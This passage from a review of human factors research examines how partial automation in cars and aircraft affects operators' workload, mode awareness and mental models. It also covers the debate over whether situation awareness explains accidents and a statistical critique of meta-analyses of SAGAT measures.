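The review covers few cars like those now on sale. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) concentrated on partial automation, such as Ford's hands-free system, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it at all times. It combined 41 studies, about half of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other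 things than when they drove manually, but their workload did not differ significantly.

The workload result and the earlier review's rest on different measures, which may explain why they seem to conflict. De Winter and colleagues' percentages come only from questionnaires, while Vasta and Biondi also included bodily signals and reaction tests. One study that Vasta and Biondi cite found that partial automation increased workload, which its researchers attributed to the effort of supervising the system for a long time. Other studies found a decrease, so the lack of an overall difference may hide real effects in both directions. Vasta and Biondi did not analyse SA. Looking away from the road makes a driver likely to miss something, but it doesn't show what the driver knows.

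### What causes the slow takeovers

In many of these experiments, researchers decided when people used automation, so they can conclude that it changed what people did. That conclusion is harder to draw in ordinary traffic, where drivers choose when to switch a system on. In one European field study, drivers using adaptive cruise control were about three times as likely to do other things while driving as those driving manually. In an American field study, there was no difference. If drivers switch on cruise control when the road is quiet, they might have picked up their phones then anyway.

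Some experiments have a similar weakness. In the study with the DVD player, everyone drove manually first and used the highly automated car last, so they may have watched more in that car partly because they had become used to the simulator. Most experiments are also short. The drives in de Winter and colleagues' analysis of workload and screen tasks averaged about an hour in total, and none exceeded three hours. They provide little evidence of how people behave after months with the same car.

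People also learn quickly from failures. In one simulator study, the automation failed without an obvious warning just as the car in front braked. Only 16 of 44 drivers responded the first time, but 36 responded the second time. Experiments with repeated failures, such as Endsley and Kaber's, are therefore a poor guide to how an operator will respond when a system fails after working perfectly for a year.

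Drivers using automation often respond late in an emergency, but how late depends heavily on the situation. In one study, a highly automated car failed two seconds before a bend, and all five drivers left the road even though an alarm sounded at the moment of failure. In another, inattentive drivers avoided a stationary object when warned five or seven seconds before reaching it. Those given five seconds checked their mirrors less and braked more than those given seven. Drivers who have lost track of the traffic can partly catch up if they have time, so the result of a takeover test depends on the length of the warning as well as the driver's awareness.

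In a 1995 simulator study, 4 of 10 drivers using adaptive cruise control crashed into a queue of stationary vehicles that the system could not detect, compared with 1 of 10 manual drivers. With so few drivers, the difference could be due to chance. The crash counts also do not show whether drivers noticed the queue too late or saw it and expected the car to brake.

One experiment comes closer to separating these explanations. Damböck and colleagues timed drivers from their first glance at a hazard until they braked, which excluded time spent looking elsewhere beforehand. When the car ahead braked hard and the automation failed, drivers in the highly automated car took 1.60 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for manual drivers. When a wild animal ran into the road and the sensors missed it, the times were 1.51 and 0.94 seconds. Drivers in the automated car therefore reacted more slowly even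 after they had looked at the hazard. They may have needed longer to understand what they saw or been waiting for the car to brake, or their feet may have been further from the pedal.

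## Pilots' and drivers' knowledge of modes and limits, 1989 to 2026

A driver who sees a hazard and waits for the car to brake may be wrong about the mode the car is in. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input or situation. For example, a car slows down behind a slower vehicle if adaptive cruise control is on, but otherwise keeps going until the driver acts.

Early research on mode errors mostly concerned simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user commanded it. An airliner's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe several causes. The system may change mode because it has reached a target, such as an assigned altitude, or to protect the aircraft. For example, if a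 Boeing 737-300 pilot commands too steep a climb and the airspeed falls too far, the system switches to a mode that restores the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. A mode change can also be a side effect of another command. In their account of the 1990 Bangalore crash, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which also activated a mode that descends with the engines at idle. The crew realised this ten seconds before impact.

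Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do, which takes more than remembering one's own last command. Mode awareness is part of situation awareness, but it depends heavily on the operator's mental model. The name of a mode on a display is useful only to someone who knows what the mode does. In a survey that Earl Wiener published in 1989, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

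### The crash near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain in cloud while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The A320's pilots could give the autopilot either a descent angle in degrees or a descent rate in feet per minute. They set both with the same knob, using a button to switch between them, and both values appeared in the same window. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 140 knots is a descent of about 800 feet per minute. The A320 instead came down at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain about 45 seconds after starting its descent.

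The crew appear to have entered "33" in the wrong mode, but the inquiry did not establish this. The Commission of Investigation concluded in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) that the autopilot was "almost certainly" using a descent rate, but it could not say with certainty why the rate was so high. The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew forgot to change the mode, failed to change it properly or set the wrong value. It thought a fault in the control unit "very improbable" but could not rule one out. Later in 1992, a control unit of this type was found to corrupt a value that the pilot had set. The FAA describes the crew's error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

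The Commission was much surer that the pilots did not notice the result, although the aircraft was descending four times too fast, its nose was unusually low and its speed was increasing. They had made few of the required checks. A late change of plan had left them with a lot to do at once, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The Commission also criticised the small letters and numbers that showed the mode, because a crew glancing at them could get "a wrong mental picture" of the automation.

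Limited knowledge may have contributed. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, and their training programme included only four approaches of this general kind. Some airlines had forbidden the descent-angle mode rather than teach pilots how to use it. But the captain knew how to respond to an excessive descent. Seven weeks earlier, he had overridden the autopilot when another A320 he was flying began to descend at 5,000 feet per minute. Near Strasbourg he remarked that they needed to watch the descent, but by then the aircraft was only about 1,000 feet above the ground.

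Airbus later changed the window to show a descent rate as "-3300", which makes the two modes hard to confuse even if the pilot has forgotten which one is active.

### Testing pilots in a simulator

An accident shows what one crew missed, but not how many other pilots would have missed it. Sarter and Woods first asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them. Of the 887 pilots, 135 replied. Their replies included 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 about the logic of automatic descents, such as an aircraft that did not start descending at the planned point. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in training, who had similar difficulties.

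To find gaps in knowledge that pilots had not noticed, Sarter and Woods worked with a flight instructor to turn the reported problems into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The flight included air traffic control instructions that required a particular piece of knowledge, and a failure of the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. In quiet moments, the researchers asked pilots what they would do in situations that the flight did not include, or what the mode display was about to show. The displays stayed visible, as in SPAM, but the researchers scored what the pilots knew and did rather than how quickly they answered.

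Twenty pilots took part. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The less routine probes went much worse:

| Probe | What the pilot had to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will increase power again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left this out |
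| Predict the mode display during takeoff | Two indications appear, one after the other | 15 of 20 missed at least one |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available | Below 2,000 feet | 15 of 20 did not know the altitude |
| Explain how to leave approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft down | Three methods work | 7 knew none, and another 7 mixed working methods with ones that would fail |
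| Use approach mode to start the descent | The pilot has to select a lower altitude first | 8 of 20 did not do this, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level |

When the glideslope failed, two indications disappeared from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at it.

Experienced pilots did better on some of the probes. All 6 trainees and 5 of the 14 experienced pilots failed to say what would happen if they asked for too steep a climb. Five trainees and two experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to reach it. But even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

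Three pilots could explain how the automatic throttle worked during takeoff but had not used this knowledge when they described how to stop. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge". Similarly, Kieras and Bovair's participants passed a quiz on the phaser bank and then tried an accumulator that could not help. A written test would have given the three pilots credit for knowledge they might not use in an emergency.

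The figures do not show how often pilots make these mistakes in ordinary flying, because the researchers chose situations they already knew to be difficult. They also only asked pilots about the abandoned takeoff rather than having them perform it, and some pilots argued that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Still, this approach has a big advantage over a total score, because each failure identifies something specific that a pilot does not know and an airline can teach.

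### Where pilots look

A pilot can lose track of the mode by not looking at the display or by not understanding it. To find out which happens, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 airline pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew for about an hour, again between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and faced events they could handle only if they were monitoring the automation properly. Afterwards they took a test of their mental model of the automation.

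In a study published in 2007, pilots looked at basic information such as airspeed and altitude much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice that the system had changed mode by itself. In other cases they looked at the display but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft.

Eye tracking alone would have missed this last group, because it records where people look, not what they conclude. It can also make pilots seem less aware than they are, since someone who feels the aircraft level off may know the mode without reading its name. A knowledge test doesn't show whether pilots look, and a pilot who knows every mode may not. Poor knowledge and failure to look also reinforce each other. For example, pilots who do not know that a mode can change by itself have no reason to look for the change.

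### Mental models as state machines

The most exact form researchers have given a mental model is a state machine, which lists the states something can be in and the rules for which state follows each event. A researcher can write one state machine for the automated system and another for what the operator believes about it, then have a computer run them side by side and search for any sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

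Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied the method to an incident in a NASA simulator study. An airline captain flying an MD-88 had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function so that the aircraft would level off there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb at the set altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

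Rushby described the autopilot with just two variables: the mode controlling the climb, and whether capture was armed. His model of the pilot was simpler still. The pilot believes that once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. In reality, the aircraft will level off if capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active. The program looked for a case where this differed from the pilot's belief, and found one in 0.24 seconds:

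| Event | Climb mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The pilot's mental model leaves out the levelling-off mode. The omission causes no problem until the last step, so an incomplete mental model can be harmless. The program is useful because it tries every sequence of events. People in Johnson-Laird's experiments fail to do this, and there isn't time to do it in a simulator study.

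It can also check repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude. When Rushby added their changes to his description, the program found a new disagreement. A pilot who told the autopilot to hold its current altitude on the way up would now disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the program found another problem with pressing the capture button twice. After one more change, the program searched all seven states the system could reach and found no disagreement.

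In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a more general method for comparing a machine with the operator's model of it, which also takes into account the display and the operator's task. Operators need to know only the differences in the machine's state that matter for the task. A model and display are inadequate if they leave the operator believing that the machine is in one condition when it is in another that calls for different behaviour, if the machine can make a relevant change that the model leaves out, or if the model includes a change that the machine will never make.

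### A cruise control that cancels itself

A simplified example shows how the search works. Suppose an adaptive cruise control switches itself off when the car slows to below 20 mph, but the driver believes that it will follow the car in front to a halt. Each column in the table gives the state after an event:

| Event | System was off | System was on | Driver believed off | Driver believed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
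| Driver presses "set" above 20 mph | On | On | On | On |
| Driver presses "cancel" | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Speed falls below 20 mph | Off | Off | Off | On |

The search starts with the system off and the driver believing that it is off:

1. Try all three events. Pressing "set" turns the system on, and the driver believes that it is on. The other two events change nothing.
2. Try all three events again from this new combination. "Set" changes nothing, and "cancel" leads back to the start. When the speed falls below 20 mph, the system switches off but the driver still believes that it is on.
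3. Stop and report the shortest route to the disagreement: press "set", then slow down.

A driver in this position is approaching a queue of traffic while neither the driver nor the system is braking. Someone who always cancels the system before reaching town could own the car for years without learning that this can happen.

Now suppose the manufacturer tries to help by making the system pause below 20 mph and resume above it. A driver who learned the old system, which switched off at low speed, will believe that the new one is off when it has only paused. In Degani and Heymann's terms, this difference does not matter yet, because the driver has to control the speed in either case. But if the driver speeds up to 25 mph, the system comes back on and the car unexpectedly accelerates towards its stored speed.

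The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a disagreement. Rushby shows how to model a forgetful pilot who checks an indicator light before every action, and he requires the pilot's belief to be right only after the pilot has acted. This requirement makes sense for the MD-88, where the pilot's own input caused the trouble. It would miss the problem with the original cruise control, because the driver is waiting for the car to brake and takes no action that would prompt a look at the light.

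The main limitation of state-machine comparison is that researchers usually invent the mental model. Rushby suggests taking it from training materials or from experts' ideas of what an operator would naturally expect. He thinks such a model is good enough for finding designs likely to cause mistakes. Researchers often don't know what a particular pilot believes. The program can prove that anyone with a certain belief will eventually be surprised, but not that anyone holds that belief. The comparison also leaves out inattention and the difficulty of recalling the right model under pressure, both of which may have mattered at Strasbourg.

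Engineers have since used similar methods on cars. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, checked a system's specification for ambiguities and found 23 transitions where it allowed more than one outcome, so two systems built to it could behave differently. In another check, they found 52 transitions where the system might not communicate its state to the driver properly. These transitions are possible causes of confusion, but the counts don't measure how many drivers were confused.

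### What drivers learn and forget

Airlines train and test their pilots, but a driver may learn about adaptive cruise control from a salesperson, the manual or trial and error. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how much this initial information matters. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. The correct description included the situations in which the system would fail, the idealised one left these out, and the incorrect one added problems that the system did not have. Everyone then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks, and answered questions about how it worked and how much they trusted it.

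With experience, the beliefs of all three groups moved towards those of the group with the correct description. Trust rose among people told about the real failures and, from a lower starting level, among those warned about imaginary ones. It fell steadily among people who had read the idealised description and then met failures they had not been told about. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on drivers' use of automation, concludes that trial and error without accompanying information is not a good enough way to develop stable trust.

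This is encouraging, but the simulator showed drivers the failures they needed to learn about. On real roads, some failures are so rare that a driver may not meet one until it matters. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people read the owner's manual and then drive a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Trust levelled off after about five drives, but limits that the drivers had read about and not experienced tended to drop out of their mental models. The process that removed imaginary problems from drivers' mental models in the simulator can therefore also remove real limits. This may help explain why the new owners studied by Carney and colleagues became much more confident over six months but not clearly more accurate.

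There is some evidence that these beliefs affect what drivers do. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared how users and non-users of the system reacted when it failed. The users' mental models influenced their reactions, but their trust in the system did not. The AAA Foundation's 2020 study, by John Gaspar and colleagues, also linked better knowledge to faster reactions, although its more knowledgeable drivers also had more experience and training.

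Most of these studies measure a mental model with a questionnaire and compare groups or total scores. A total score gives every belief equal weight. A driver who answers 19 of 20 questions correctly but thinks the car brakes for every stopped vehicle is in more danger than one who answers 14 correctly and knows that it doesn't. A state-machine comparison could help researchers choose better questions by identifying which beliefs lead to a dangerous disagreement and in exactly which circumstances.

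Ford's system ignores some stopped vehicles above about 65 mph. A driver who has seen the car brake for stopped vehicles in town has good reason to expect the same on the motorway, where it may not brake. The owners' complaints to NHTSA show that some drivers do expect this, but not how many, since people who were never surprised had no reason to complain. To find out, a researcher could ask owners what their car will do if there is a stopped vehicle ahead, first at 40 mph and then at 70.

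## Whether situation awareness explains anything, 1991 to 2015

Suppose a driver sees a stopped vehicle, waits for their own car to brake automatically, and hits the vehicle. An investigator might write that the driver had lost situation awareness (SA). Since the early 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether this explains the crash or just describes it in other words. If SA is only a loose description, it is also unclear what a SAGAT score measures.

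### One label for many processes

In *Situation awareness*, Sarter and Woods (1991) described situation awareness (SA) as important but poorly defined. In the conference proceedings *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994), Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, listed some of the definitions then in use. One described SA as a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission's goals, another as a skill, and another as a "sixth sense".

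By 1995, Sarter and Woods regarded SA as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities" (quoted by Moens and colleagues). A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the display, may have forgotten what it showed, or may not have worked out what the new mode would do. These failures need different remedies, so saying that the pilot lacked SA does not help a designer choose one.

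Endsley replied by separating knowledge from the processes that produce it. In a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, she calls the knowledge "situation awareness" and the processes "situation assessment". This answers part of the objection, since many processes can have a single product. Her taxonomy of errors also makes most of the distinctions a designer would need. But the knowledge itself may not be one thing. Durso and colleagues tested 12 controllers and found that those who knew more about the present left more work undone, while those who knew more about the future left less. If that result holds up, a single SA score combines kinds of knowledge that should be measured separately.

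### Circular explanations

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, distinguished between using SA to describe a phenomenon and treating it as a cause. He thought SA was useful as a description because it encourages researchers to find out how the design of a machine affects the people using it. But researchers who treat SA as a cause may infer poor awareness from an error and then use the poor awareness to explain the same error.

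Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, accuses the NTSB of circular reasoning about a crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, in which 49 people died after an airline crew took off from the wrong runway. An explanation of this kind goes as follows:

1. The crew took off from the wrong runway.
2. They must therefore have been wrong about where they were, so they had lost situation awareness.
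3. They took off from the wrong runway because they had lost situation awareness.

The second statement is probably true, but the third adds nothing to it. Crews don't knowingly use the wrong runway, so the explanation would fit every accident of this type and would not help the airport decide what to change. To avoid circular reasoning, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, the cockpit recording might show where the pilots thought they were, and the signs and charts might show why they thought so.

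Charles Billings went further in Garland and Endsley, arguing that deficient SA "doesn't 'cause' anything" and that the causes are things like diverted attention or too little time to gather information. This seems too strong. If a driver believes that the car has detected a stopped vehicle, that belief can be why the driver doesn't brake. But an investigator who explains a crash this way has to say what the driver believed and have some evidence for it other than the crash.

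A researcher who wants to use SA in an explanation without arguing in a circle should therefore:

- decide in advance what the operator needs to know;
- measure that knowledge separately from the outcome;
- use an outcome that could turn out well or badly whatever the operator knows;
- rule out other reasons for the outcome before calling poor SA its cause.

The charge of circularity doesn't apply to Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, because they measured comprehension separately from how long people took to decide after the expert system failed. People who had used full automation scored lower on comprehension and took longer to decide, but they could have scored lower without taking longer. The experiment doesn't prove that poor comprehension caused the delay, because automation could have slowed people down in another way, such as by putting them out of practice.

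Some experiments are harder to classify. In Garland and Endsley, Richard Pew describes one in which pilots in a simulator approached an airport with two runways. A second aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway, but turned towards the pilot's own at the last moment. The researchers treated the time each pilot took to avoid it as a measure of SA. Pew thinks this is reasonable if experts agree that the response depends mainly on awareness. But a slow response may come from caution, since many pilots in Pritchett and colleagues' study asked questions before acting. The pilots' times did differ between displays, so the method can show which display leads to faster action, but not that awareness is the reason.

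Dekker also objects that "loss of situation awareness" compares what an operator knew at the time with what an investigator found out later. After any accident, someone can find a fact the operator missed. In one criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator had lost SA and so had negligently caused an accident that killed two people. Dekker imagines a lawyer getting a doctor to agree that good care requires accurate SA, and then asking whether the doctor knew about a drug reaction the patient had 18 years earlier in another state.

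Endsley denies that the concept implies blaming the operator. Her test has some protection against hindsight, because researchers work out before the simulation begins what operators need to know. The distinction between ideal and attainable SA would also help the doctor, who could not have known about the reaction if no available record mentioned it. But courts and accident investigators start from the outcome and don't have to make this distinction, so Dekker's warning applies much more to them than to experimenters.

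### Folk models

Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader attack in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, which researchers often blame when operators fail to check an automated system. They argued that concepts like this replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no possible observation could falsify these concepts, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

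Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, that none of them is the same as performance, and that theories about them make predictions that could prove false. They also pointed to the large number of experiments on these concepts, but this is a weak argument because it shows that researchers can obtain scores, not that the scores measure what they are supposed to.

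The argument that SA yields testable predictions is better. One prediction is that operators will have less SA when a machine does more of the work. This can be falsified, since SA rose with automation in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment with nuclear operators.

The general claim that good SA improves performance is harder to test. Endsley accepts that people can understand a situation and still make a bad decision, or misunderstand it and be lucky, so no single case counts against the claim. Researchers can also blame the measure when they don't find the difference they expected. The usual way of calculating a measure's sensitivity encourages this, because it assumes that the theory is right. Dekker and Hollnagel were therefore right that researchers can explain away results that contradict the theory, although SA can be tested, which they denied. Researchers could prevent this by stating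 before the experiment which result would make them give up the prediction.

### The perceptual cycle

Critics have also objected that perception, comprehension and projection do not happen one after another. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replies that her model does not treat the levels as a fixed sequence, and that people can use their understanding of a situation to decide what to look for. For example, a driver may look at the tracking icon because they expect cruise control to lose its target on a bend, in which case projection comes before perception.

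This is a fair account of her theory, which already included goals and mental models that direct attention. But SAGAT is usually scored as the percentage of correct answers at each level, which measures what drivers knew when the simulation stopped, not whether they looked at the icon because they expected it to change.

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock proposed an alternative in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues, based on psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1976 description of the perceptual cycle. In this cycle, people's expectations guide what they look at and do, and what they find changes those expectations. Smith and Hancock define SA as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness", by which they mean the ability to keep producing the right knowledge and actions as a situation changes. In their view, what a driver knows at any moment is a product of this ability.

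Smith and Hancock insist that the standard for good situation awareness (SA) must come from the task, not the person doing it. If people could choose their goals as they went along, their SA would always be perfect, because whatever they noticed would be what they were trying to notice. An air traffic controller, for example, can't decide that two aircraft are far enough apart just because they look it.

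A researcher taking this approach would put an operator in various situations and record the order of glances, questions and actions. For example, the researcher would record whether a driver checks the icon when the car ahead changes lanes, and whether the driver gets ready to brake if the icon has gone out. This would show how awareness develops, which a freeze can't. But glances don't reveal what people conclude, as the eye-tracking study of 747 pilots found. And if the researcher infers the ability from how well people do the task, that ability can't also explain why they did it well.

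### Awareness in the whole system

Other researchers argue that SA belongs to a whole system of people and tools. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser:

| Agent | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas analyser | Senses the level of toxic gas | Compares it with a threshold | Indicates that long exposure could be harmful |
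| Firefighter | Reads the meter | Works out that the level is dangerous | Sees the need to leave the building |
| Incident commander | Sees the firefighter pause in the doorway | Decides that the crew is at risk | Switches to a defensive response |

The commander doesn't need to know the meter reading, and learns enough from the firefighter's pause without anyone speaking. Stanton and colleagues conclude that team members need compatible knowledge, which may be quite different from shared knowledge. They define distributed situation awareness as the knowledge in use for a particular task within a system, whether a person or a device holds it.

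To measure distributed SA, they map this knowledge as a network. They tried the method on the operations room of a Royal Navy frigate, after observing crews in a training simulator:

1. They interviewed an expert about decisions during air, surface and submarine attacks. The questions covered what the expert was looking for, what information was available and whether any of it was uncertain.
2. They picked out "knowledge objects" from the answers. When the expert said that the plan depended on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and climatic conditions, they recorded "threat", "intelligence" and "weather".
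3. They linked the objects with simple relations, such as "has", "knows" and "causes", and marked which objects were in use in each phase of the mission.

The full network had 64 objects, and Stanton and colleagues treated the 12 with at least five links as the core. Five of these were in use while the crew identified targets and ten while it attacked them. "Intelligence" mattered only during planning, but the enemy's "intent" mattered in five of the seven phases. A designer could use this finding to check that information about intent reaches everyone who needs it as the mission goes on.

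However, the network depends heavily on the interview and on how the analysts code it. If they had split "weather" into wind and visibility, the number of links would have changed, and possibly the core objects. Other experts checked the results. Stanton and colleagues describe the network as the ideal collection of knowledge for a mission, so it doesn't show what a particular crew knew or whether they were right. If one crew knows the range of an enemy missile and another is badly mistaken about it, "range" is in use in both networks.

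Endsley objects that displays and devices contain information but aren't aware of anything. This is partly a dispute about words, because when Stanton and colleagues say the gas analyser has SA, they mainly mean that it holds relevant information. Her more serious objection is that under distributed SA, information only has to be somewhere in the system, even if the person who needs it doesn't have it. Stanton and colleagues can answer this in principle, because they require each person to know enough to do their own job. But researchers have to test people individually to find out whether they know enough, and the network doesn't include such tests.

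In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton offered distributed SA as an answer to Dekker, arguing that systems, rather than individuals, lose SA. Their example is a collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, where a truck driver did not stop for a passenger train and 11 passengers died. Prosecutors charged the driver, but a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues point out that physical features of the crossing obscured the train, that information about earlier near misses had not been passed on, and that a risk assessment had not raised enough concern to get barriers installed sooner.

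These explanations are good because an investigator can check each one without assuming anything about the driver's awareness. The general theory adds much less. Salmon and colleagues state that a system loses SA because SA is an emergent property, meaning it arises from interactions between the parts. But by their account SA is equally emergent in systems that don't lose it, so emergence can't explain why one did. Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, likewise concluded that in the crash of Air France flight 447 the crew, cockpit and aeroplane systems together had lost SA. If the crash is the only evidence that the system lost awareness, this explanation can be as circular as saying that the pilot lost it.

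*Let the reader decide* (2015) presented distributed SA as a new paradigm. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues took the more modest view in *State-Of-Science* (2017) that no single approach suits every problem. This seems right. To find out whether a driver knows that cruise control has lost its target, a researcher should ask the driver. A map of the system is more useful for finding out why the car did not alert the driver.

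### The same objection to mental models

A sceptic could similarly argue that a mental model is just whatever an interview, drawing or questionnaire produces, and there is some evidence for this. In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's analysis, the similarity of team members' mental models predicted how well the team worked together when researchers measured it with Pathfinder, but not when they used questionnaires. The two kinds of method probably don't measure the same thing equally well.

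Hitchcock, like Schulz, worried about who sets the standard when researchers score a person's mental model. Even an aircraft's altitude depends on whether one measures it from the ground or sea level. Researchers can agree on a definition of altitude before they ask the question, but it is harder to agree on the one correct way to think about a whole system.

Mental models can also lead to circular explanations. If the only evidence that a driver had the wrong mental model is that the driver braked late, the mental model doesn't explain the late braking. A researcher could avoid this by measuring the belief separately from the braking. Suppose some drivers say in an interview that their car brakes for any stopped vehicle, and others say that it doesn't at high speed. When approaching a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, the first group should wait for the car to brake, which the researcher can test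 in a simulator. If both groups brake at the same time, either the interview didn't capture what they believed or the belief doesn't affect when they brake.

Kieras and Bovair avoided the problem differently, by explaining the phaser bank to only one of their two groups. They therefore didn't have to infer the difference in knowledge from the performance they wanted to explain.

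## How well the measures work, 2019 to 2026

Measuring what operators know separately from how they perform avoids circular explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the measure is sensitive or that its scores predict performance. Most experiments are too small to settle either question alone, so researchers have pooled the results of hundreds of them. They have reached different conclusions, mainly because they disagree about which results to count.

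### Endsley's 243 studies

Endsley, who invented SAGAT, also carried out the largest review of it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021; first published online in 2019) covered 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and similar methods.

Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT was sensitive, meaning it detected a difference that theory predicted, in 85.5% of 152 studies. Its sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies where researchers used it as Endsley intended, with freezes during the task, a separate analysis for each level or query, and enough participants. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 79% in the other 88 studies, where some researchers asked questions only at the end of a trial or added all the answers together. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

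Endsley also looked at two common complaints about SAGAT, that it tests memory and that the freezes disturb people. She found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, so people with good memories don't seem to have an advantage. This only partly answers Durso and colleagues, who pointed out that controllers may not need to remember what they can look up on the screen. As for the freezes, none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, while 6 of 15 found that SPAM did one or the other.

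SPAM had other problems. Operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so their answers may describe only the quieter moments. Their response times also vary with workload, and some people give up some accuracy to answer faster.

Endsley concluded that SAGAT and SPAM were "equally predictive" of performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, report that 89% of the studies with objective measures in Endsley's review found that SA predicted performance, and that the average correlation was 0.46. If that is right, variation in SA is associated with about a fifth of the variation in performance, which would be a strong result for a psychological test.

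### When one success is enough

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, went back to the papers behind these figures and objected to how Endsley had counted them. She gave each paper a score for each SA measure it used:

- 1 if at least one positive correlation between SA and performance was statistically significant (p < 0.05);
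- 0.5 if none was significant but at least one came close (p < 0.10);
- 0 if none came close.

A paper that reported ten correlations would therefore score 1 whether all ten were significant or only one was. Endsley then averaged the correlations in each paper, leaving out any that were not significant or close to it. Bakdash and colleagues call this significance filtering.

Suppose a study of 24 operators finds correlations of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05 between SA and three measures of performance. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the one-tailed test that Endsley used, and about 0.27 to come close. Only the 0.45 reaches either threshold, so the paper scores 1 and contributes an average of 0.45, although all three correlations average 0.23.

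Filtering also makes success likely even when the real relationship is modest. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and each study has 24 participants:

1. A single test has a 41% chance of finding a significant correlation, so it has a 59% chance of missing.
2. The chance that three independent tests all miss is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or about 21%.
3. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is therefore about 79%.

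These numbers are realistic, because the typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. The three tests would involve the same people, so they would not be independent, and the true chance is probably somewhat below 79%. But testing more correlations can raise a paper's score and never lower it. Even if SA had nothing to do with performance, a paper with three independent tests would have a 14% chance of scoring 1, and a paper with ten would have a 40% chance.

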